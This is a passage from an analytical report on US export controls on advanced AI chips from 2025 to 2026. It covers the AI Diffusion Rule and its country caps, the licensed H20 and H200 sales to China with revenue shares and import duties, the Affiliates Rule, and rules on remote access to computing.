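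A fixed limit also gradually covers products that nobody meant to restrict. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined over 900 chips and found that the limits were beginning to affect CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers and servers. It concluded that BIS either had not intended to control CPUs or had not expected them to reach the thresholds for years. The exemption for gaming chips has the same weakness because its limit of 4,800 is also fixed.

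Companies have good reasons to dislike frequent rule changes. The A800 took effort to design and was legal to sell without a license for only about a year. One commenter warned BIS that companies unable to follow the complex October 2022 rule might stop harmless sales to be safe. Others wanted BIS to consult industry before publishing such rules, as it had during the 2010 reform. BIS replied that the items moved during that reform were already under State Department control, so there was no hurry. A six-month delay on chips would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

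That answer explains why BIS may have to act suddenly once it has decided on a change, but it doesn't help a company planning a chip years in advance. BIS also acknowledged that the controls might give Chinese suppliers an opportunity, and said it would adjust the rules if necessary.

Still, leaving the rules alone would have been worse for the controls' purpose. The TPP limit of 4,800 stayed in place throughout, but chip-to-chip links, density and memory also turned out to matter, and changing only the TPP limit would have missed all three. Engineers need a stable limit to design a product, but they can also use it to design the most capable product the rules allow.

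## Ranking countries: the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

At the end of 2024, an American company needed a license to sell one H100 to China but could send ten thousand to Brazil, Malaysia or Germany without one. The Biden administration tried to change this in its last days in office with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. The rule required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement to different degrees for different countries.

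### Chips in third countries

The first problem was diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where sales needed no license. Such purchases had been illegal without a license since October 2023, when BIS began to control sales by the location of the buyer's headquarters. But if a buyer in Malaysia hid its Chinese parent, the seller saw no need to apply for a license, and no official reviewed the sale beforehand. With a worldwide license requirement, the government would see where the chips were going and who would use them.

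The second problem was the size of the data centers that companies were planning abroad. BIS had written its earlier controls on the assumption that even a few chips could help a hostile army. The new rule targeted clusters of many thousands of chips, which developers need to train the most advanced AI models. BIS expected leading developers to build far larger clusters by 2030, and thought that a model trained or stored abroad was easier to steal, even if a trustworthy company held it in an allied country.

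However, BIS accepted that American developers might have to build some large clusters abroad to stay ahead, and that foreign users would find valuable applications that American firms would miss. It therefore aimed for "staged" diffusion, to give the government time to study each generation of models before the largest clusters and the most advanced models spread.

### Three groups of countries

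The license requirement covered chips in 3A090.a, the more powerful of the two classes BIS had defined in 2023, and computers containing those chips. BIS also extended the advanced computing version of the FDPR worldwide, so the requirement applied to chips from foreign factories. BIS treated exports differently depending on their destination.

The most favored group consisted of 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies with both their operations and headquarters in this group or the United States could receive chips under a new license exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It required the same paperwork as License Exception STA: an ECCN, a signed statement and a notice with each shipment.

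China, the other countries in Group D:5 and Macau stayed under a presumption of denial, wherever in the world their companies wanted to use the chips.

All other countries were in a middle group, which included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and 16 of the 27 EU members. BIS would presume approval of license applications for each country until the chips it had licensed for that country reached a cap, and would refuse applications after that. Poland, one of the 16, could receive many American military parts under STA but only a limited number of AI chips.

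BIS named two tests for the favored group. A country's government had to have measures against diversion, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which companies would use AI to advance interests the country shared with the United States. BIS did not explain how it applied these tests to individual countries, so the rule doesn't show why Spain passed and Portugal failed.

### What the caps meant in chips

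BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), adding up the scores of all the chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the cap of 790 million for each middle-group country comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 H100s

The table converts the other limits in the same way.

| Limit | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| The same country, if its government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580,000,000 | Up to 100,000 |
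| One buyer under the low-volume exception, per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| One national validated end user in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

BIS evidently calculated its quotas for national validated end users in H100s, because every one is an exact multiple of 15,825, roughly the TPP of one H100. Counting TPP instead of chips meant that a processor twice as fast would use twice as much of the cap. It also meant that a weaker chip outside 3A090.a, such as the H20, did not count at all.

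The cap applied to the total a country could install over three years, and it was the same for India as for Malta. Governments that promised to protect the chips could get the cap doubled, but none were listed as having done so when BIS published the rule.

The low-volume exception, License Exception LPP, let smaller buyers get chips without a license. Suppose a Polish university wants 1,000 H100s. It certifies that it has not used up its allowance for the year, and the exporter ships the chips directly and sends BIS the certificate within 30 days. For any shipment of about 200 H100s or more, the exporter must also notify BIS before shipping. A Polish cloud company that wants 10,000 H100s needs a license and must attach a purchase order, and its order uses up a fifth of Poland's cap.

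The exception was also the easiest part of the rule to abuse. BIS counted a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer, but 30 buyers that appeared to be unrelated could together receive more than a country's entire cap in one year. To prevent abuse, BIS relied on the certificates, the notices and a ban on using the exception for sales through distributors. All of these would leave a trail for investigators, but a shell company could easily sign a certificate.

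### Trusted data centers

The Polish cloud company could not get 60,000 H100s under an ordinary license, but it could apply to become a validated end user, a buyer that BIS has vetted in advance and that can receive chips without individual licenses. BIS had opened this program to data centers in October 2024, and the new rule divided it in two.

National validated end users could come from any country outside Group D:5 and Macau. They needed a separate approval for each country where they operated, each with its own quota that rose every quarter through 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the quotas to keep these companies' clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips that a company receives under a license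 count against the host country's cap, but once the company becomes a validated end user, its new chips count only against its own quota. Several such companies could operate in one country, so a government willing to cooperate could end up with far more than 50,000 H100s.

One passage of the rule required an arrangement between the US government and a company's home government for this status, while another said only that officials "may" seek assurances. The difference mattered for a country like Poland because, under the first reading, its companies could not qualify until Washington and Warsaw reached an agreement.

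Universal validated end users had to come from the United States or the 18 favored countries. A single approval let them build data centers anywhere outside Group D:5 and Macau. In place of a fixed quota, BIS limited the shares of their computing power that they could put in different places:

- no more than 25 percent outside the favored group
- no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it
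- for American companies, no more than 50 percent outside the United States

An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore install up to 70,000 of them in the United Arab Emirates, which is more than the national cap. A company a tenth that size could install only 7,000. The percentage limits kept most computing power in the United States and allied countries as companies grew, but they gave the largest American cloud companies the best access to the middle group of countries.

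Both kinds of company had to meet the same security conditions, much more demanding than anything in the 2010 reform. They had to protect their systems to FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services that handle sensitive data, and have an outside auditor confirm this every year. Server rooms could have no windows, and they needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an alarm system that brought a response within 15 minutes. The companies could have no ties to the Chinese armed forces or intelligence services and had to stop depending on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips and networking equipment. They had to report the location of their chips twice a year. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would verify that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals between the chips and secure servers nearby.

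These were "higher fences" of the kind Wolf had described in 2010. The new rule added guards, audits and physical checks to the promises and records that STA had relied on. It also used access to chips to push foreign companies away from Chinese equipment.

### The first control on model weights

The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds to a user. Exporters can send weights by copying a file. Anyone who obtains them can run the model without paying to train it, and can more easily remove the safeguards that stop it from helping users make, for instance, a biological weapon.

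BIS created a new entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS required a license to send the weights to any country, with a presumption of denial for companies from outside the favored group. Companies in the group could store the weights almost anywhere outside Group D:5 and Macau if the building met the security conditions. BIS used training computation as a proxy for a model's capabilities and promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

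A middle-group country that put its whole allotment of 50,000 H100s into one data center could reach this threshold. At 40 percent of their peak speed, a plausible rate for training, the chips would perform 10^26 operations in about two months. The 1,700 H100s allowed under the low-volume exception would take nearly five years, too long to be practical. If a company trained such a model in Poland on chips covered by the rule, a new version of the FDPR would bring the model's weights under US control too.

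The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted weights that a developer had published for anyone to download. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published one. If someone released an open model as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer operations would no longer be controlled. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download, and that controls on models already available from foreign sources would be ineffective.

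The control still allowed foreigners to use American models over the internet, but it affected companies that rent out computing power. Buyers in the favored group had to promise not to let customers from outside the group use chips received under License Exception AIA to train a 4E091 model. BIS also warned American cloud companies that if they trained such a model for the US subsidiary of a foreign firm, handing over the weights could be an illegal export.

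### Did the rule revive the tiers of 2010?

Lawyers and officials soon spoke of the three groups as tiers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the rule a "tiered, worldwide licensing framework." These tiers resemble the computer controls of 1996, which also ranked countries, more closely than the tiers that the Obama administration proposed in 2010, which ranked items.

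| | Computer tiers, 1996 | Item tiers, 2010 | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials ranked | Countries | Items | Countries |
| Main tests | Weapons programs, export controls and relations with the United States | Military advantage and who else supplied the item | Protection against diversion and shared interests in AI |
| What varied with the rank | How fast a computer could be before it needed a license | How many destinations needed a license | How much computing power a country could receive |
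| What would ease the restriction | A move to another tier, or a higher threshold | A smaller advantage or more suppliers | A promise of protection by the country's government |

Under the 2010 initiative, officials would have put the H100 in one tier for the whole world, based on how large an advantage it gave the United States and who else could make a comparable chip. If they had found the advantage critical and the chip almost exclusively American, they would have put it in Tier 1, and exporters would generally have needed a license even for Britain. They would have moved it down as foreign companies caught up. In 2025 BIS took the chip's importance as given and set restrictions by the buyer's country, regardless of whether another country made a rival chip. Britain could get the H100 without a license, Poland could get it up to a cap, and China could not get it.

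The 2010 item tiers and the Diffusion Rule's country groups could have worked together. A licensing policy needs to account for both how sensitive an item is, which its tier reflects, and how far the government trusts the buyer, which the country's group shows. The planners of 2010 had meant to match countries to their item tiers later. The Diffusion Rule also ranked items to a small extent, since chips in 3A090.b needed a license for far fewer destinations than those in 3A090.a. But performance alone separated the two classes, without the test of foreign supply that was half of the 2010 criteria.

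The rule did not revive the 2010 tiers for chips, but that test did reappear in the control on model weights, where the best published model set a threshold for control that would rise as better models were published. This is closer to the 2010 idea than anything in the chip controls, and simpler, because officials can test a published model themselves instead of estimating what foreign factories produce.

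The rule also avoided the main weakness of the 1990s controls, which was that buyers could link many slower machines into a cluster. A cap on a country's total computing power removes most of the benefit of doing this, at least for chips powerful enough to count toward the cap.

### Objections and replies

Morrison Foerster notes that industry, partner countries and allies all protested. On the day the rule was released, Nvidia argued that it would restrict technology already common in gaming computers and weaken American companies without making the country safer. The complaint about gaming technology was overstated, because BIS had extended an existing license exception to let chips not designed or marketed for data centers go without a license to all destinations except Macau and the countries in Group D:5. Nvidia's other complaint was harder to answer, because the rule restricted sales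 to dozens of countries that had done nothing wrong.

Microsoft took a middle position in February 2025. It supported the security standards but wanted the new administration to drop the caps, warning that customers who could not count on American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers. BIS had accepted this old argument, known as foreign availability, for model weights, but it did not estimate how soon Chinese companies could fill orders from the middle group. If those companies could not make enough chips even for China, the caps would cost American firms little for a few years. American firms might still lose customers later, since companies plan data centers years ahead.

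The European Commission objected that the rule treated EU member states differently, and said that Europe's purchases of American chips were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule would also have been awkward in practice because goods move freely within the EU, yet a German company that had received chips under License Exception AIA would have needed US permission to pass them to a Polish one.

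BIS had anticipated some of these objections in the rule. It argued that the low-volume exception and the validated end-user programs would let most trade continue, and that a three-year schedule of limits would make the policy predictable. It expected the rule to add only about 800 filings a year. It also gave companies four months to comment before they had to comply, which it had not done in October 2022. It defended restricting friendly countries on the grounds that Chinese buyers had used subsidiaries in many places, so a control on a few suspect countries would send them elsewhere.

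That reply is a better argument for a worldwide license requirement than for the caps. A license lets officials check who owns a Portuguese buyer and refuse the sale if they find a Chinese parent. Refusing an honest buyer because Portugal has reached its cap of 50,000 chips does nothing more to prevent that deception. The caps served the other aim, which was to keep the largest clusters in the United States and a few allied countries, and to give governments and companies in the middle group a reason to accept American security conditions.

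### Suspension and repeal

Exporters were to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025. Two days before, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS, which had issued the rule, argued that it would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

The announcement didn't change the regulations, so for the next 18 months the EAR still contained a worldwide license requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce. The administration had not settled what the replacement would look like. Parts of the rule had also codified or reinforced earlier BIS guidance, and according to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear whether those parts were still valid. Companies had to decide where to build data centers without knowing what the next rule would require.

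The Bureau of Industry and Security repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 as part of a rule on remote computing, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule took effect on November 19 and removed the worldwide license requirement, the control on model weights and several license exceptions. The United States no longer has a specific export control on the weights of advanced AI models.

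One of the two parts BIS kept is License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets private companies outside Group D:5 and Macau receive controlled chips to develop, make or store such products for customers outside those places. For example, a server factory in Mexico can use it to receive chips that would otherwise require a license.

The other is the worldwide reach of the advanced computing FDPR. An advanced chip that a Taiwanese foundry makes with American technology remains subject to the EAR even when it goes to a country for which no license is required. BIS can therefore restrict a new destination by adding it to the license requirement, without first extending its jurisdiction over foreign-made chips. It did this in the same rule for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

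## Licensed sales to China in exchange for payment, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. A month later, it suspended the AI Diffusion Rule. By January 2026, it was considering applications to sell China the H200, which calculates nearly seven times as fast as the H20, and was charging a 25 percent duty on the chips. Over the same period, the administration issued a broad rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, then suspended that rule as part of a trade truce.

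### The H20, blocked and released

Nvidia had been selling the H20 in China without a license because the chip fell just below the limits in entry 3A090. BIS did not change those limits, but, as Nvidia told its investors, the government informed the company on April 9, 2025, that it now needed a license to send China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory bandwidth or transfer rate. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, faced a similar restriction on its MI308.

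Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume sales, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to talks with China over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers buy mainly from Chinese suppliers.

In August 2025, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China, according to Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). He had first asked for 20 percent, the article reports, and he called Nvidia's H20 chip "obsolete." A letter from three House Democrats, Sánchez, Doggett and Thompson (2025), quotes Trump's account of what he told Nvidia: "pay us as a country something because I'm giving you a release."

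A payment to the Treasury doesn't make a chip less useful in a supercomputer, so if the H20 was dangerous in April, it was still dangerous in August. If it was obsolete, there was little reason to require a license. Sánchez and colleagues called the arrangement a "mafia-style shake-down" and wanted BIS's experts to decide licenses on technical grounds.

The deal brought in little money. In November 2025 Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter, and a 15 percent share of that would be $7.5 million. China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia about whether H20s could be tracked or turned off remotely, which gave Chinese companies a reason to hesitate.

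### The January 2026 test

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 percent. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

BIS turned the announcement into a regulation on January 15, 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters still need a license for every chip that needed one before. The change is in how officials decide the applications. They had presumed denial for the H200 and similar chips, and they now decide case by case if a chip meets two limits:

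- its total processing performance (TPP), the measure of calculating speed, is below 21,000
- its total DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its working memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second

The second limit applies to a property that TPP doesn't measure and that made the H20 good at answering users' questions. The table shows how three chips measure against both limits, based on their makers' published specifications.

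| | Nvidia H200 | AMD MI325X | Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second, in trillions | 989 | 1,307 | 2,250 |
| TPP | 15,824 | About 20,900 | 36,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, in gigabytes per second | 4,800 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Review for a buyer in China | Case by case | Case by case | Presumption of denial |

The MI325X falls below the TPP limit of 21,000 by less than half a percent, so BIS probably chose that limit with the chip in mind. The B200 exceeds both limits.

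A single-die version of the B200, which has two dies, would score about 18,000, with a bandwidth of 4,000, and fall within both limits. Nvidia had designed several reduced chips for China under the earlier rules, but another would be unlikely to qualify under the new rule. The rule covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it, and it ties the volume allowed for China to American sales, which a chip made only for China would not have.

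### What the exporter has to certify

An application gets case-by-case review only if the exporter supplies a set of certifications and supporting data. The main ones are:

- The exports will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users.
- Exports of the product to China and Macau will total no more than 50 percent of what American customers have received for use in the United States since the product went on sale, measured in TPP.
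- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and nobody on the Entity List will take part in the sale or use the chips remotely.
- The Chinese customer has procedures for screening remote users, and the exporter gives BIS a list of the intended ones from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- A customer that rents out computing power will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named on the license without BIS's permission.
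- The customer's site has physical security, which the exporter describes.
- An independent laboratory will check every shipment in the United States before it leaves.

The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale. It can test a sample from each batch, and it confirms the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, transfer rate and memory capacity. The testing guards against an exporter shipping a more powerful chip than the license allows, but it provides no information about the buyer.

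If American customers had received a million H200s, the cap would let Nvidia export up to 500,000 to China. BIS wanted to ensure that China's computing capability would not exceed America's, but the cap applies to each product separately, so sales of the MI325X would not count toward the H200 limit. The cap also grows as American customers buy more. By comparison, under the AI Diffusion Rule, Poland or India could have received the equivalent of 50,000 H100s over three years through ordinary licenses.

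The supply condition revives an older purpose of export controls. The Export Control Act of 1949 was partly meant to keep scarce goods in the United States, but the 2010 reformers said little about shortages. In 2026 AI chips were scarce enough that BIS wanted American buyers served first.

The conditions on buyers are harder to reconcile with recent policy. In 2020 BIS stopped trusting exporters to identify civilian buyers, and its 2022 controls covered every buyer in China. The January rule again depends on identifying harmless customers, and it relies partly on Chinese cloud companies to screen their own clients. Officials review each sale, which they did not do under the old exception for civilian buyers, and BIS has promised to check the certifications routinely. But US officials have few ways to find out who is using a server in China.

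Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba also develop AI models and publish the weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the rule's condition on model weights would require BIS's permission to publish a model trained on licensed chips, though the rule does not mention publication.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers outside China and Macau. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, can therefore get a more favorable review for H200s in Beijing than for the same chips in Malaysia.

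### The import duty

The case-by-case policy applies only to exports from the United States. A foundry in Taiwan makes the H200, and officials would still presume denial if Nvidia shipped the chips directly from there to China. The chips therefore have to pass through the United States, where the laboratory tests them and the government collects its 25 percent.

Trump created the duty by proclamation on January 14, the day before the BIS rule took effect. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) bases it on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the duty covers a narrow set of chips and products not intended for use in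 the United States. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists imports for American data centers and for repair among the exemptions.

An importer therefore owes none of this duty on an H200 bound for a data center in Texas, but pays 25 percent on an identical chip bound for Shanghai. Importers can usually reclaim the duty on goods they later export, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation doesn't allow it for these chips (EY, 2026).

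The duty differs slightly from a share of revenue. It depends on the value Nvidia declares at the border, which may not match what the Chinese customer pays, and Nvidia owes it before it has sold anything in China.

### Is it a tax on exports?

The Constitution forbids taxes and duties on goods exported from any state, and the Supreme Court has read this ban strictly. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* reports that in 1998 the Court struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports, even though Congress had approved the charge and called it a user fee.

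The Tax Policy Center described the 15 percent arrangement of August 2025 as an export tax in effect, though neither the companies nor the administration used the term. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said that the Commerce Department was still working out the "legality" and that the government might make similar deals with other companies, according to PC Gamer. According to an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, the executive cannot impose a new tax without authority from Congress, whatever it calls the payment.

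The 2026 duty addresses some of these objections because it applies to imports. The constitutional ban covers exports, and Congress has given the President some power over imports. heise online's *AI Chips for China* describes the duty as a customs construct designed to get around the ban. Critics can reply that it works like an export tax, since the government charges it on chips because they will be exported and doesn't refund it when they are. The administration also required exporters to bring the chips into the United States to qualify for favorable review, so sellers to China would find the duty hard to avoid.

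That link also matters under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which forbids any fee "in connection with" a license application. The government can argue that customs officers collect the duty on imports under a different law, and that BIS charges nothing for the license. An opponent can point out that Trump announced the 25 percent payment as a condition of the sales. A court would have to decide whether the ban's application depends on the payment's form or its purpose.

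Nobody appears to have sued over either payment. The Cato Institute says plaintiffs must show an injury, and the companies most obviously injured, Nvidia and AMD, accepted the 2025 deal rather than risk losing the Chinese market. Peter Harrell, a National Security Council official under President Biden, also expected them not to sue, but thought other exporters eventually would if such fees became routine, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). The Lawfare article identifies more possible plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, American AI companies whose Chinese competitors receive the chips, and American customers whose orders arrive late. Those customers would have trouble proving their case if exporters honor the supply condition.

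### What the United States approved and what China let in

BIS expected the rule to bring about 100 more license applications a year. By May 2026 it had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that BIS approved three more buyers of Nvidia and AMD chips in July, including a unit of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that month that exports so far had been "minimal." The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

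By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which in August began to approve imports case by case, starting with ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. Ten companies could have bought about a million H200s. Chinese officials were planning to admit fewer than 200,000, according to an earlier report in The Information. They wanted companies to use the H200s to train models and to prefer Chinese processors for running them.

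As a result, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Both governments' rules allow the chips to be held in Hong Kong, because it is outside the mainland but US regulations treat it as part of China.

Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 H200s. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. If that had paid for the whole stockpile, each chip would have cost $4,000, far below any plausible price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the sales, or the stockpile is smaller than two unnamed people told Reuters.

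The $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. If the chips' customs value equaled their sale price, the duty on them came to about $600 million.

On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company's forecast for the next quarter includes no such sales, but that alone proves little, because Nvidia also forecast no data center revenue from China in August and then sold $2.4 billion worth, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). Harvey Jones, the chair of Nvidia's board, acknowledged that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace," according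 to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Beijing was holding back chips that Chinese companies still wanted, apparently to protect demand for Chinese processors. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion.

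### The Affiliates Rule

A company on the Entity List can evade its restrictions by buying through a subsidiary that BIS has not listed. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on September 30, 2025, automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies.

According to the Federal Register, BIS counts both direct and indirect ownership and adds up the shares of several owners. For example, one listed company might own 30 percent of a factory in Shenzhen and another 20 percent. Neither company controls the factory, but together they own 50 percent, so an American supplier would need the same license to sell to the factory as to its owners.

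The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. In October 2025 China announced broad export controls on rare earths, and at the end of the month Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in which each government would suspend its new measure for a year. BIS suspended the rule from November 10 and estimated that this would spare exporters 245 license applications. That figure probably understates the rule's reach, since many companies drop a sale rather than apply for a license they expect BIS to refuse.

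BIS had set the rule to return automatically on November 10, 2026. Days before, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension through January 10, 2027. In early December 2026 the rule was still suspended, but the separate headquarters test for advanced chips still applied. A Chinese company's subsidiary therefore needed a license for an H200 but could buy many less sensitive goods without one.

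The notice gives no reason for the extension. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents it as part of the truce, and China's actions support that reading. On November 9 China also extended two suspensions by two months. One pauses a ban on sending dual-use items to 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The other pauses measures against 11 entities on China's "unreliable entity list." Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) traces that decision to trade talks in New York and Washington in September.

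### Controls as bargaining tools

The case for bargaining is that every export control costs American companies sales, and relaxing one may leave the United States safer if China gives up something more valuable in return, such as a threat to cut off rare earths that factories across the country need. The government can also restore a suspended rule quickly. Lutnick also argued that selling chips would make Chinese developers depend on American technology. Beijing limited its imports, evidently to prevent that dependence, so the H200 was worth less as a concession than its price in Shenzhen suggests.

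Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip" and weakening existing safeguards. He pointed out in July 2026 that BIS had added no Chinese company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest pause in more than a decade. Reuters had reported that the Commerce Department was delaying the listing of more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Kessler replied that it was important to enforce the existing list. If the report is right, the truce limited US export controls beyond the one rule the United States had agreed to suspend.

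Payment could also influence which exports are approved. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, wrote after the 15 percent deal that licenses now appeared to be "up for sale," and Harrell warned that agencies might approve dangerous exports for the money. At $600 million a quarter, the payments are small compared with the federal budget, so the temptation is small, but it would grow with sales. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether money had affected approvals, because BIS gave Congress its list of H200 applications in confidence.

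The United States also finds it harder to persuade allies to adopt controls that it might trade away. It wants the Netherlands to restrict ASML's business in China further, and ASML would lose those sales even if the United States later traded away its own restrictions.

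## From shipped chips to rented computing: the rules of 2026

A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best chips may still be able to rent them. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore used the chips at a Norwegian data center run by Nscale, a British company. The subsidiary accounted for 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. BIS would have presumed denial if Nvidia had applied to ship the same chips to Beijing. The rental needed no license under BIS's long-standing view of the law, but in November 2026 BIS brought large rentals abroad under the EAR.

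### Why renting was not an export

The EAR cover goods, software and technology that pass from one country or person to another. When ByteDance rents a chip in Norway, the chip stays there. ByteDance sends programs and data over a network and gets results back, but it doesn't obtain the chip or the know-how to make one. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity in this way is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly concluded that a foreigner could use a program on an American server without causing an export, as long as he could not download it.

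The regulations do treat it as an export when an American laboratory explains controlled technology to a foreign researcher, because the researcher leaves with the knowledge. A company that rents chips to train an AI model also leaves with something valuable, because it can keep using the model after the rental ends.

Supporters of tighter rules call this a loophole. Jensen Huang, back as Nvidia's chief executive after resigning in November, disagreed, telling the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that remote access was "a feature of the last policy" (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). He has a good legal case, since BIS had published its position, confirmed it, and asked cloud companies about the problem in 2023 without acting. But Huang also told the senators that there is "largely no difference" between using the chips remotely and possessing them. If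 he is right, it made little sense to permit remote use while forbidding possession.

A data center can cut off a tenant's access to chips, which is impossible once the chips themselves are in Shanghai. The United States can also collect intelligence more easily on computing inside its own borders, which the Carnegie Endowment thinks is one reason Chinese companies prefer to rent elsewhere. Even so, Carnegie's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) argued in May that the United States would eventually have to restrict cloud access in some form if it continued to restrict China's access to frontier AI.

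### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress tried to settle the matter by changing the statute. In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the office of Senator Dave McCormick, one of the bill's sponsors, notes that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access." The bill would let BIS regulate remote access alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, issue licenses for it and punish violations, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

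Before using this power, officials would have to determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill also covers software and technology, so BIS could in principle restrict foreigners' use of programs hosted on American servers. The bill would not restrict any particular customer until BIS wrote rules under it.

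Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in April 2025. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that he brought it to the floor on January 12, 2026, under a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill in December, but both versions stalled in the Senate Banking Committee. FDD Action, an advocacy group, was still urging passage in June, and in early December SemiAnalysis listed the bill among legislation yet to come.

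### Chinese companies outside China

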